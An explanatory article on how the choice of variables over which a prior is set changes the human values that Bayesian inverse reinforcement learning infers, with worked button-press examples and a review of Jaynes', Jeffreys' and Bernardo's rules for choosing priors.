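# How the choice of parameterization shapes inferred human values

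## What does a program assume when it infers what someone wants?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what someone wants from what they do. A program receives a record of a person's choices and a description of the circumstances in which the person made them. It returns a reward function, which assigns each action in each situation a number for how good that action is for the person. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer supplies the reward function, and the program searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car joining a congested motorway. From recordings of earlier merges, a program can estimate how much a typical driver cares about safety and about speed.

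Some programs just copy behaviour, which is simpler than inferring a reward function, but a reward function still applies when the surroundings change. A cyclist who dislikes hills will dislike them in a new city too, where a list of her old turnings is useless. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how two fields took up the problem of inferring reward functions independently. Economists, who call their version dynamic discrete choice, mostly want to predict how people would respond to a new tax or rule. Machine-learning researchers mostly want to train software and robots. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

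In AI safety, Stuart Russell proposed in 2019 that a beneficial AI should aim only to realize human preferences, should start out uncertain about what they are, and should treat human behaviour as the ultimate evidence of them. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, see Bayesian IRL as a way to put this into practice. The program starts with probabilities for what the person might want and updates them as it observes the person's behaviour. A designer can specify the starting probabilities over rewards, over the long-run value of actions, or over behaviour itself, and choices that seem equally neutral can lead to different conclusions about the same person.

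### Two rooms, two buttons

Most work on IRL describes the person's circumstances as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations the person can be in), a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor, and dynamics (the probability of each next state given the present state and action). "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that matters for what comes next.

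A small example has all of this structure. A person moves between two rooms, A and B. Each room has a green button, which keeps the person where they are, and a red button, which moves them to the other room. There are therefore two states and two actions, and the dynamics are deterministic. A reward function for this person is four numbers, one for each button in each room, and finding out what the person wants means finding those numbers.

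The discount factor, γ, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. In the two rooms, γ is 0.9, so a reward one press away counts for 90% of its full value and a reward ten presses away counts for about 35%.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Here it might be "in A, press green four times out of five; in B, press red nine times out of ten". The Q-function is the total discounted reward from taking an action now and acting optimally afterwards. It differs from the reward because a button can be worth pressing for where it leads. The Bellman equation makes the connection exact:

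Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

R is the reward, s′ is the next state, and E averages over the possible next states (in the two rooms there is always just one). The value of an action is its reward now plus the discounted value of the best action the person can take next.

The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus a reference value for the same state. If the reference is the value of the best available action, that action has an advantage of zero and every worse action has a negative advantage. Other papers use the average Q-value of the actions the person would take. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this version in chess as how much a move gains over the player's habit.

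Suppose the person gets a reward of 1 for each press of green in room A and nothing for any other press. Staying in A forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The other values follow from the Bellman equation.

| Room and button | Reward | Q-value | Advantage over the best button | Probability of pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, green (stay) | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.87 |
| A, red (go to B) | 0 | 8.1 | −1.9 | 0.13 |
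| B, green (stay) | 0 | 8.1 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| B, red (go to A) | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0.71 |

The last column needs one more assumption. Someone who always acted optimally would never press red in A, and a single stray press would rule this reward function out. Real people are less tidy, so most programs use the Boltzmann model, in which people choose actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their scaled value:

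P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ over a′ of exp(β Q(s, a′))

The scale β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. When β is zero they choose at random, and as it grows they get closer to always choosing the better action. In the two rooms β is 1, so a button worth 1 more than its neighbour gets 73% of the presses. Ramachandran and Amir built the first Bayesian version of IRL on this formula in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), and the formula remains the usual choice.

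The formula is slightly odd because its Q-values assume that the person will act perfectly from the next press onwards, while the formula itself assumes that the same person keeps making mistakes. Economists have a version without this mismatch, in which the person always picks the best action, but "best" includes passing influences that the observer cannot see. If those influences follow a Gumbel distribution, the choices look Boltzmann to the observer, and a smoothed maximum that allows for future influences replaces the plain one in the Bellman equation.

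The model also makes some less obvious assumptions. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person follows one fixed policy throughout, without exploring or improving. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that several earlier attempts to model imperfect people made the same assumption. The observer usually also assumes that the person understands the dynamics, which is, as Rawat and Rust say, a strong assumption. Someone in A who would love to be in B but believes that the red button does nothing has no reason to favour either button, so a program will infer that staying and leaving are worth the same to them.

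### Running the Bellman equation backwards

Going from rewards to Q-values takes work, because the unknown Q-values stand on both sides of the equation. One standard method is to guess them, compute the right-hand side, put the answer back in and repeat. Each round shrinks the error at least by the factor γ, which is slow progress when γ is close to 1. Going from Q-values to rewards takes a subtraction:

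R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

For the green button in B, the table gives 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0, which is correct. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) presents a program based on this asymmetry. On a grid of 144 squares, it needed 0.77 seconds per effective sample of a reward function. A program that used the same sampling technique but worked forwards from rewards needed 18 seconds.

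When rewards depend only on state and action, reward functions and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result that also covers rewards that depend on where the person ends up. For those rewards, the Q-function determines only the average reward over the possible destinations. A similar correspondence holds when Q means the value of continuing with some fixed policy, and *IQ-Learn* (2021) uses it to justify searching over Q-functions instead of rewards.

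The result holds only if the observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor is below 1, and there are as many rewards as Q-values. Ramachandran and Amir attach rewards to states only. In the two rooms, that would give two rewards and four Q-values, so most sets of Q-values would match no reward function. With a reward for each button in each room, there are four of each.

Rewards and policies do not correspond in this way, because many reward functions produce the same policy. Boltzmann probabilities depend only on the differences between Q-values in the same room. If the person gets an extra 0.5 for every press, whichever button it is, all four Q-values rise by 5 and the last column of the table stays the same. A reward function here also has four free numbers, while a policy has only two because the probabilities in each room must add up to 1. Reward functions that share a policy can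 differ in ways that matter more than a constant. In one of the test grids that Bajgar, Abate and colleagues used, the demonstrator heads for a corner where the walk ends. The corner may be rewarding, or it may be mildly unpleasant but still the quickest way out of somewhere worse.

### Three places for a prior

Bayesian inference handles this kind of ambiguity by considering many hypotheses at once. The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before the behaviour is observed. The likelihood is the probability of the observed behaviour if the hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two for each hypothesis, then rescaling the results so that they sum to 1, gives the posterior, which is the probability of each hypothesis after the behaviour is observed.

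If someone presses green twice in room A, the likelihood under the reward function in the table is 0.87 × 0.87, or about 0.76. If all four rewards are zero, each press is equally likely to be either button, so the likelihood is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. An observer who began with even odds between the two hypotheses should now favour the table's reward function by about three to one.

With two hypotheses, even odds obviously means a probability of one half for each. But a real program has to consider every possible set of four numbers. A prior over a continuum is a density, an amount of probability per unit of some quantity, and the designer has to choose that quantity.

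A program usually assumes a prior over rewards. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform distribution between fixed limits, a bell curve or a sharper peak around zero if most states probably matter little, and a distribution with weight at both ends if there are a few goals and every other state has a low reward. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) also places a prior on rewards and a second one on the Boltzmann scale, and the policy follows from the reward and the scale.

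A designer might instead put the prior on the Q-function, since the likelihood needs nothing else. Drawing a bell curve over each Q-value does this. But a program can compute with Q-values and still keep its prior on rewards. Both programs by Bajgar and his co-workers do so, exploring Q-functions because it takes less computation. The 2024 program includes a correction factor to convert the prior from rewards to Q-functions.

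The prior can also go on the policy. Schapire (2007), in *Imitation learning with a value-based prior*, judges policies in advance by their value in a rough model of the task. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, also derive the rewards from the policy, though they began from the reward in other work that year. Here they call the Boltzmann form "rather awkward and hard to justify" and find it more natural to state one prior on policies and another on how close to optimal the person is. Because a policy does not determine the reward, they still need a weighting over reward functions, so starting from behaviour only postpones the assumption about rewards.

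Even a designer with no opinion about the rewards makes an assumption by choosing which quantities the prior is uniform over. Ramachandran and Amir advise anyone who is "completely agnostic" to make the prior uniform over rewards. That prior is generally not uniform over Q-values or probabilities, because the conversion stretches some regions more than others. Leaving out the prior doesn't avoid the choice, because Bayes' rule without a prior is equivalent to Bayes' rule with a constant prior over whichever quantities the program uses.

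The remaining option is to abandon the posterior and report only the reward function that makes the behaviour most probable. This involves no density, but many reward functions tie for first place, so something has to break the tie, such as a penalty on large numbers or the point where the search began. Choi and Kim (2011) showed that most existing IRL algorithms each return a MAP estimate, the hypothesis with the highest posterior density, under some prior. One of these algorithms, published by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000, looks for rewards that make the best action better than the second-best by as wide a margin as possible. It has no explicit prior, but Ramachandran and Amir proved that, when the program knows the person's complete policy and the policy is optimal, the algorithm returns the MAP estimate for a prior on rewards with a sharp peak at zero.

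## Why is a prior that is neutral about one quantity not neutral about another?

A prior that is flat over one quantity is usually not flat when converted to another, because the conversion lowers the probability density where it stretches the scale and raises it where it compresses the scale.

In the simplest case, a person repeatedly chooses between pressing a green button and a red one, and neither press affects what happens later. An observer can describe the person's choices by p, the probability of pressing green, or by the log-odds, x = ln(p / (1 − p)). The log-odds are 0 when both buttons are equally likely, rise without limit as p approaches 1 and fall without limit as p approaches 0. Under the Boltzmann model, they equal β times the difference in value between green and red. In room A of the earlier example, where β is 1, green is worth 10 and red 8.1, so the log-odds are 1.9 and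 p is 0.87. Although p and x determine each other, a prior on p is a belief about behaviour and a prior on x is a belief about values.

### Converting a density

Write f(x) for the density on the log-odds scale and g(p) for the density on the probability scale. A short stretch of log-odds, of length dx, corresponds to a short stretch of probabilities, of length dp. Both stretches contain the same hypotheses about the person, so they must hold the same amount of probability:

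f(x) dx = g(p) dp

Dividing by dp gives the change-of-variables rule:

g(p) = f(x) × |dx/dp|

The factor |dx/dp| is the Jacobian, with an absolute value because one quantity may fall as the other rises. For log-odds, the Jacobian is 1 / (p(1 − p)), which is 4 when p is 0.5 and about 101 when p is 0.99. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 moves p from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising them from 4 to 5 moves p only from 0.982 to 0.993. A prior that is flat on the log-odds gives both steps equal weight, even though the second covers an interval of p about twenty times shorter.

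The rule for several quantities at once has the same form. If a program computes the numbers y = (y₁, …, yₙ) from the numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), then

g(y) = f(x) × |det(∂x/∂y)|

where ∂x/∂y is the matrix of partial derivatives and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which a small volume changes. Stan's *Reparameterization and Change of Variables*, a chapter in the guide to a program for Bayesian statistics, gives the conditions: the conversion must be differentiable, and no two sets of x-values may give the same y-values. If the conversion only shifts, rescales or adds quantities together, the determinant is the same everywhere and a flat prior stays flat. The Boltzmann formula is curved, though, and the maximum in the Bellman equation puts kinks in the conversion between rewards and Q-values.

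### A vague prior that expects decisive people

An analyst who knows nothing about the person might put a normal prior on the log-odds, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10. This prior favours neither button and is wide enough to allow for log-odds of −15 or +15, but it puts most of its weight on the person nearly always pressing the same button. Log-odds above 2.2 put p above 0.9, and log-odds below −2.2 put it below 0.1, so about 83% of the prior's weight falls on values of p below 0.1 or above 0.9. About 65% falls on values below 0.01 or above 0.99. A prior flat on p would give those two regions 20% and 2%.

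Newman, Villa and King (2025), in *Logistic regression models*, plot this density for several standard deviations and call its shape a bathtub because it is concentrated at both ends. They also convert a prior that is flat on p, which becomes a bell-shaped curve on the log-odds, with density p(1 − p) and a standard deviation of about 1.8. Someone who thinks in log-odds would probably see this curve as a strong assumption that the two buttons are fairly close in value.

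SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, which documents commercial software for modelling people's choices, gives 10 as the default prior standard deviation for every coefficient. In a worked example from SAS, ten people each choose one of eight chocolates, and the prior on the value of dark over milk chocolate has a variance of 1,000. According to the documentation, analysts often make the variance large to get a "noninformative" prior. For two chocolates that differ only in being dark or milk, the prior in the example puts about 94% of its weight on choice probabilities below 0.1 or above 0.9.

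The effect gets stronger with more options and more attributes. The Khakieconomics blog post *Choosing priors for logit choice models* (2019) simulates a market with four options under normal priors with standard deviations of 1, 5 and 20. Under the widest prior, one option takes almost the whole market in nearly every simulation. Keeping the standard deviation at 1 but describing the products by 100 attributes instead of 3 has a similar effect, because each attribute adds variance to a product's total value.

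Even a conversion that only adds and subtracts can matter if the prior is not flat. Choices among options A, B and C reveal only differences in value, so analysts usually make one option the reference and put the prior on the others' differences from it. Suppose A is the reference and B − A and C − A get independent normal priors with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between B and C then has a standard deviation of 1.41, so the analyst has assumed, probably without meaning to, that B and C tend to differ more from each other than either does from A. With B as the reference, the same priors would assume that A and C tend to differ most. *A Symmetric Prior for Multinomial Probit Models* (2019) attributes to this practice a dependence of fitted probabilities on the reference option, and recommends putting the prior on the original values and deriving the prior on differences from that.

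### Three presses out of four

Suppose the observer now sees four presses, three of them green. The likelihood is p³(1 − p). With a prior flat on p, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood, and its mean is (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 0.667. A prior flat on the log-odds has a density proportional to 1 / (p(1 − p)) on the probability scale. Multiplying this by the likelihood gives p², and the posterior mean is 3/4, or 0.75. So of two observers who both meant to assume nothing, one expects the person to press red a third of the time and the other a quarter of the time.

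After k green presses out of n, the first observer's mean is (k + 1) / (n + 2) and the second's is k / n. The first observer's prior has the same effect as adding two presses, one of each colour, to the second observer's data. Those two presses can change the mean a lot when n is 4, but they hardly change it when n is 400. If 300 presses out of 400 are green, the means are 0.749 and 0.750.

The second prior, which is flat on the log-odds, is not quite a probability distribution, because a constant density over an infinite line has an infinite total. This causes no problem after three green presses and one red one, and the normal prior with a standard deviation of 10 gives almost the same mean, 0.746. But after four green presses out of four, the prior flat on the log-odds yields no posterior. The normal prior then gives a mean of about 0.98, and the prior flat on p gives 0.83. The expected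 rate of red presses is therefore about 2% under the normal prior and 17% under the prior flat on p.

Ecologists have met the same problem in real data, because they often model the probability that a species lives at a site through its log-odds. In *A comment on priors for Bayesian occupancy models*, Northrup and Gerber (2018) reanalysed bird counts from 1,046 sites in Oregon, changing only the variance of the normal prior. The results for the song sparrow did not change. For the gray jay, which observers had seen at 109 sites, the link with mature forest was clear at variances of 1, 10 and 100, but at 1,000 the 95% interval included zero. Newman and colleagues cite another example from the statistician Subhash Lele. With about 30 observations, two mathematically equivalent ways of writing the model gave estimates of 0.30 and 0.67 for the probability that a species occupies a site and observers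 miss it on every visit.

Seaman, Seaman and Stamey (2012) warn in *Hidden Dangers of Specifying Noninformative Priors* that a diffuse prior on a model's parameters can be highly informative about a function of those parameters, and that users often fail to notice. Value-inference programs are especially vulnerable to this problem because their users typically care about a quantity several computations away from the one on which the prior is set.

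### What survives a change of variables

Maximum likelihood gives the same answer whether a person is described by the probability p of pressing green or by the log-odds. The likelihood is the probability of the observed presses rather than a density over hypotheses, so changing the parameter doesn't introduce a Jacobian. After three green presses out of four, the maximum likelihood estimate is p = 0.75, or equivalently log-odds of 1.10.

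A full posterior also stays the same under reparameterization, provided that the analyst converts the prior with the Jacobian. Bob Carpenter demonstrates this in a case study for Stan, using ten trials with four successes. With a flat prior on the probability of success, the posterior mean is 0.42. Carpenter then rewrites the program in log-odds with the Jacobian included and gets 0.42 again. When he leaves the Jacobian out, the mean drops to 0.40, because the prior is now flat on the log-odds, even though the program still contains a line declaring a uniform prior on the probability.

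Some summaries of the posterior depend on the parameterization, even though the posterior itself doesn't. With a prior flat on p and three green presses out of four, the posterior mean of p is 0.667, whichever variable the computer works in. The mean of the log-odds under the same posterior is 0.83, which corresponds to a probability of 0.70. Both figures are correct, but the first averages p and the second averages log-odds. The median corresponds to the same hypothesis on either scale, because half of the posterior lies on each side of that hypothesis in both cases.

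Flat priors depend on the parameterization, as the two observers found. An analyst could avoid this by choosing one prior and converting it whenever the variables change. But the guide to Stan, citing the statistician Andrew Gelman, notes that people tend to choose certain natural families of priors in whatever variables they are using, so a new parameterization usually means a new model.

### Why the highest point moves

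A MAP estimate depends on the parameterization even if the analyst converts the prior correctly. The estimate is the point where the posterior density is highest, and the Jacobian raises some parts of the density more than others.

On the probability scale, the first observer's posterior is proportional to p³(1 − p), which peaks at p = 3/4. On the log-odds scale, the Jacobian multiplies this by p(1 − p), giving p⁴(1 − p)², which peaks at p = 2/3. The observer's beliefs are identical on both scales, but the hypothesis with the highest probability density changes from a person who presses green three times out of four to one who presses it twice out of three.

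| Estimate of p | 3 green out of 4 | 300 green out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Posterior mean, prior flat on p | 0.667 | 0.749 |
| Posterior mean, prior flat on log-odds | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| MAP, prior flat on p, peak found on the p scale | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| MAP, prior flat on p, peak found on the log-odds scale | 0.667 | 0.749 |

The location of a prior's peak also depends on the variable used to plot it. In *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors*, Cerquides (2021) considers a coin with a prior density that peaks at both p = 0 and p = 1. The same prior has a single peak at p = 1 when plotted against 1/p, and a single peak at p = 0 when plotted against the arcsine of p. Cerquides proposes locating the peak relative to a fixed way of measuring distance between probability distributions, the one behind Jeffreys' rule for choosing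 priors. For three green presses out of four and a prior flat on p, this puts the posterior peak at p = 0.70 whichever variable the analyst uses.

Penalties have the same problem because they are usually priors in another form. Adding a penalty proportional to the square of a parameter gives the MAP estimate under a normal prior on that parameter. With a standard normal prior on the log-odds and three green presses out of four, the estimated probability of a green press is 0.62. If the analyst converts this prior to the probability scale and finds the MAP estimate there, it is 0.66. Anyone who describes such a penalty as a mild preference for simple hypotheses therefore also has to specify the variables in which the hypotheses are simple. This also applies to the penalties in language-model training.

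More data brought the two MAP estimates together here, but the model had only one unknown. *Hyperparameter Estimation in Bayesian MAP Estimation* (Dunlop, Helin and Stuart, 2019) studies problems in which a program must recover a whole function from noisy measurements, along with settings such as how quickly the function varies. The program can search for the function directly, or it can write the function as a transformation of standard random noise and search for that noise, and the statistical model is the same either way. As the data become unlimited and the measurement noise shrinks, the direct search recovers the true settings under the conditions the paper analyses, while the search for the random noise does not. The number of unknowns also grows in this setting, so the Jacobian's contribution can grow as fast as the data's.

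### Most likely weights or most likely functions

In *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023) examine the same issue in machine learning, where the parameters are a model's weights and the standard penalty on squared weights amounts to a normal prior. In one experiment, they fitted a curve to noisy points with a linear model that adds up bumps, each with its own weight. They then rewrote the model in terms of the inverse of each weight, converted the prior correctly and refitted the curve.

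In the original version, the prior density for a weight w is proportional to exp(−w²/2), which is highest at zero, so the fit uses small weights and few bumps. In the inverted version, the Jacobian multiplies this density by w², making it zero at w = 0 and highest near w = ±1.4. The second fit uses more bumps and produces a rougher curve, although the underlying probabilistic model is the same. Qiu and colleagues also give a more extreme construction. For any weight w₀, an analyst can rewrite the model in terms of (w − w₀)³. This compresses the neighbourhood of w₀ so much that the density there becomes infinite, and the MAP estimate is w₀ whatever the data are.

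Since people want a model for its predictions, an obvious remedy is to look for the most probable function instead of the most probable weights. Two sets of weights that make the same predictions are then the same hypothesis. Qiu and colleagues derive the quantity to maximize:

log-likelihood + log prior on the weights − ½ log det J

The matrix J measures how much the model's outputs respond to small changes in the weights, averaged over a chosen set of inputs. On a synthetic problem with a known prior and noise level, the method that uses J found functions with higher posterior density and smaller errors on new data than ordinary MAP estimation did.

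The remedy also has serious problems. Most neural networks contain units that can be swapped without changing the function. When two such units have identical weights, small opposite changes to them cancel out, so det J is zero and the density is infinite. These settings therefore score higher than all others, regardless of the data. Adding a small constant to J removes the infinities, but the method can still fit badly. When the program assumed ten times the true noise, the determinant term outweighed the data. The designer also has to choose which inputs to average over. In the synthetic problem, averaging over a narrow range of inputs instead of the range in the test data made the predictions worse. The estimate no longer depends on the choice of weights, but the designer still has to decide how to measure distances between functions.

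Computing the determinant also takes too much computation for large networks, so Qiu and colleagues built an approximation that needs less. It had lower errors than ordinary MAP estimation on seven of eight regression datasets, but the gain on image classification was small, with accuracy rising from 96.3% to 96.4% in one test. They end by asking how much the lack of invariance matters in practice, since engineers do not keep rewriting their models and have tuned their methods to standard parameterizations. This is a reasonable defence of penalties on network weights, which have a long record of good predictions. It is a weaker defence when inferring what people want, because researchers there have no standard parameterization, and good predictions cannot single out one reward function among the many that produce the same behaviour.

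## Can a rule pick a prior that gives the same answer in every parameterization?

Researchers who cannot agree on which variables describe what people want might still agree on a rule for choosing priors. The rule would assign a prior to a statistical model, and that prior would express the same beliefs whichever variables the model was written in. Statisticians have proposed several such rules, mostly to replace an older one that lacks this property.

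### The principle of indifference

The older rule is the principle of indifference, which gives alternatives equal probability when there is no known reason to favour any of them. It works for dice and cards, and sometimes for less obvious cases. In *Indifference*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen describes a puzzle posed by the naturalist Buffon, in which someone drops a needle on a floor ruled with parallel lines two needle-lengths apart. If every distance from the nearest line and every angle is equally likely, the needle should cross a line with probability 1/π, or about 32%. People who have tried it got results close to this.

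If a rule gives every alternative the same probability, the result depends on how the alternatives are listed. *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, a 1996 review by Kass and Wasserman, gives an example from the statistician Glenn Shafer. If the alternatives are that there is life around the star Sirius or that there isn't, life has a probability of 1/2. If they are life, planets without life, and no planets, it has a probability of 1/3. Kass and Wasserman don't think this matters much in practice, because a scientist can usually see which level of detail suits the problem.

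The choice is harder for continuous quantities. Van Fraassen imagines a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and asks how probable it is that a cube has an edge of at most 1 cm. If all edge lengths are equally likely, the answer is 1/2. If all face areas up to 4 cm² are equally likely, it is 1/4, because a cube with a 1 cm edge has a face area of 1 cm². If all volumes up to 8 cm³ are equally likely, it is 1/8. In *Simplicity and indifference*, Wolfgang Schwarz reads the principle of indifference as giving equal probability to alternatives that are similar in some respect, and says the tricky part is explaining what should count as similarity.

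The mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a geometric version in 1889. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. A chord is longer than the side exactly when its midpoint lies within half a radius of the centre.

- If all distances from the centre to the midpoint are equally likely, the probability is 1/2.
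- If the midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle, the probability is 1/4, because the inner circle has a quarter of the area.
- If one end of the chord is fixed and all directions from it are equally likely, the probability is 1/3, because the triangle's corner takes up 60 of the 180 available degrees.

Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed.

### Jaynes: symmetries of the problem

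The physicist Edwin Jaynes disagreed in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973). Bertrand's question does not specify the circle's size, its position or which way the observer is facing. Jaynes argued that if the question has a definite answer, that answer cannot depend on these. He therefore applied indifference to whole problems instead of events, so that two people who face the same problem with the same information should assign the same probabilities.

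To see what this implies, let f(r, θ) be the probability density, per unit of area, of finding the midpoint at distance r from the centre in direction θ. Observers facing different ways must agree, so f cannot depend on θ. Observers looking at circles of different sizes must agree too, which leaves only densities of the form

f(r) = q r^(q − 2) / (2π R^q)

where R is the radius of the circle and q is any positive number. Under this density, the probability of a long chord is (1/2)^q. Bertrand's answer of 1/3 comes from a density of a different form, so it drops out. Finally, a straw that crosses one circle also crosses a second circle slightly to the side, and observers of the two circles must agree as well. Only q = 1 satisfies this condition, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague then tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle on the floor, and the chord lengths from 128 successful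 tosses matched the prediction closely.

Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, shows that the same symmetries can produce all three of Bertrand's answers. Jaynes was thinking of straws, which land independently of the circle. Suppose instead that someone throws a dart and draws the chord whose midpoint is where the dart lands. Moving the circle then changes the chord but not its midpoint, so the condition for observers of the two circles gives q = 2 and a probability of 1/4. If someone uses a spinner to pick a point on the circumference and spins again to pick the chord's direction, the probability is 1/3, and this procedure doesn't depend on the circle's size or position either. The symmetries therefore give a definite answer only after we specify how the chords are produced.

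Jaynes said he could not see how to apply the method to some problems, such as finding the probability that a mixture is at least three-quarters wine when it is known to be at least half wine. Inferring preferences seems closer to the wine problem than to the straw problem. In the two-button example, one obvious symmetry is that swapping the buttons' colours should make no difference, but a prior flat on p, the probability of pressing green, and a prior flat on the log-odds both satisfy it. Nobody knows the process that gives people their preferences well enough to choose a prior from it, as the method does with the tossing of straws.

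### Jeffreys: how much the data can tell apart

In 1946, Harold Jeffreys proposed a more general rule, which puts more prior density where a small change in the parameter makes a large difference to the data one would expect to see. Fisher information measures this sensitivity. It is the squared slope of the logarithm of the likelihood with respect to the parameter, averaged over the possible observations.

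For one press of a button, the log-likelihood is ln p if the press is green and ln(1 − p) if it is red. The slopes are 1/p and −1/(1 − p), so the Fisher information is

I(p) = p × (1/p)² + (1 − p) × (1/(1 − p))² = 1 / (p(1 − p))

Jeffreys' prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which here is 1/√(p(1 − p)). It puts about 41% of its weight on values of p below 0.1 or above 0.9. A prior flat on p puts about half as much weight there, and the wide normal prior on the log-odds puts about twice as much. After three green presses out of four, the posterior mean is 0.70, between those of the two flat priors.

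The rule gives equivalent priors in every parameterization because of the chain rule. The slope with respect to the log-odds x is the slope with respect to p multiplied by dp/dx. Squaring and averaging gives I(x) = I(p) × (dp/dx)², and taking the square root gives

√I(x) = √I(p) × |dp/dx|

Jeffreys' prior follows the change-of-variables rule for densities, so an analyst who applies Jeffreys' rule on the log-odds scale gets the same prior as one who applies it to p and converts the result. With several parameters, the Fisher information is a matrix and the prior is proportional to the square root of its determinant. Changing variables multiplies the determinant by the square of the Jacobian, so the square root is multiplied by the Jacobian's absolute value, which is again the factor used to convert the density.

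Jeffreys' prior is also flat in a sense, but it spreads its weight evenly over distinguishable behaviour instead of over a parameter. Cerquides pictures the possible values of p as points on a quarter-circle, where values farther apart along the arc are easier to tell apart from data. Jeffreys' prior gives equal weight to equal lengths of arc, so the range from 0 to 0.1 gets about three times as much weight as the range from 0.5 to 0.6. Jermyn (2005), in *Invariant Bayesian Estimation on Manifolds*, shows that with Jeffreys' prior, a MAP estimate based on this distance is always the maximum likelihood estimate.

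Several other arguments lead to the same prior. Kass and Wasserman describe one based on one-sided ranges, such as all values of a parameter below some limit. Ideally, such a range with 95% posterior probability would contain the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. With most priors, the gap between these two percentages shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of observations n grows, but with Jeffreys' prior and a single parameter it shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

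### When the stopping rule changes the prior

Fisher information averages over everything the observer might have seen, so Jeffreys' prior depends on how the experiment was designed. Suppose the observer planned to watch exactly four presses and saw three green ones. The prior is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), and the posterior mean is 0.70. Now suppose the observer planned to stop at the third green press, which came on the fourth press. The expected number of presses is 3/p, which changes the Fisher information and makes the prior proportional to 1/(p√(1 − p)). The posterior mean falls to 0.67, even though the person pressed the same buttons and the observer's plan is no evidence about what the person wants.

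Kass and Wasserman mention the possible reply that the choice of experiment is itself informative, but they note that most statisticians consider the prior's dependence on the experiment undesirable. It violates the likelihood principle, which holds that experiments with proportional likelihoods should lead to the same conclusions. Also, if an analyst uses Jeffreys' prior for one experiment and then updates on another, the result can depend on which experiment the analyst processes first.

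Models with many parameters cause a different problem. Suppose an instrument measures each of many objects twice, and its error variance is unknown. If an analyst applies Jeffreys' rule to all the unknowns at once, the estimated error variance approaches half the true value as the number of objects grows. Jeffreys knew his rule could behave badly in models with unknown averages, and recommended treating those averages separately from the other parameters. Doing so corrects the estimate here, but the analyst must then decide how to group the parameters, and the prior depends on that decision.

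### Bernardo: a prior for each question

José Bernardo suggested in 1979 that the analyst should first state the quantity of interest. *Reference Analysis*, his 2005 review of the method, defines a reference prior as one that maximizes the missing information about that quantity, which is how much an observer could still learn about it by repeating the experiment indefinitely.

The information gained from an experiment is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior and the prior, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For d unknowns and a large number n of repetitions, the expected gain is approximately

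(d/2) ln(n / 2πe) + ∫ π(θ) ln( √det I(θ) / π(θ) ) dθ

where π(θ) is the prior density and I(θ) is the Fisher information. The prior appears only in the second term, which is largest when π is proportional to √det I. With a single unknown and a well-behaved model, Bernardo's method therefore gives Jeffreys' prior.

With several unknowns, the method first holds the quantity of interest fixed and finds a prior for the other parameters. It then averages those parameters out and finds a prior for the quantity of interest. When that quantity is the instrument's error variance, the estimate converges to the true value instead of half of it. But another question about the same model can require another prior, since Kass and Wasserman note that changing the parameters' order of importance generally changes the result.

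An example from the statistician Bradley Efron shows why one prior may not serve every question: a prior with little influence on any single value can overwhelm the data on their combined size. Suppose a program measures how much someone cares about each of 100 things, with an error variance of 1 on each measurement. Jeffreys' prior is flat here, so the estimate for each thing is just its measurement, which seems reasonable. Now suppose the program uses the same prior to estimate how strongly the person cares overall, measured by the sum of the squares of the 100 values. Measurement error already inflates the sum of the squared measurements by about 100, and the posterior mean adds another 100 instead of correcting for this. If every true value is 1, the true sum is 100, but the program's estimate is about 300.

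Clarke and Wasserman, in *Noninformative Priors and Nuisance Parameters*, study this conflict between priors suited to one quantity and priors suited to the whole set of parameters. They propose a compromise prior that maximizes the missing information about the quantity of interest, minus a penalty for departing from a prior on all the parameters. The conflict is awkward for a program that infers rewards, because its designers usually want to use the same posterior to answer many questions.

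In his review, Bernardo accepts that the search for a single prior representing ignorance was misguided. He proposes reference priors as agreed standards for scientific communication, chosen, like jurors, so that the evidence outweighs earlier opinions. Jeffreys held a similar view by the 1950s, when he compared choosing a prior to agreeing internationally on units of measurement. Kass and Wasserman also favour this interpretation. They consider Jeffreys' rule and its variants reasonable when data are plentiful, but warn against trusting any default when the sample is small relative to the number of parameters.

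### The subjectivist answer

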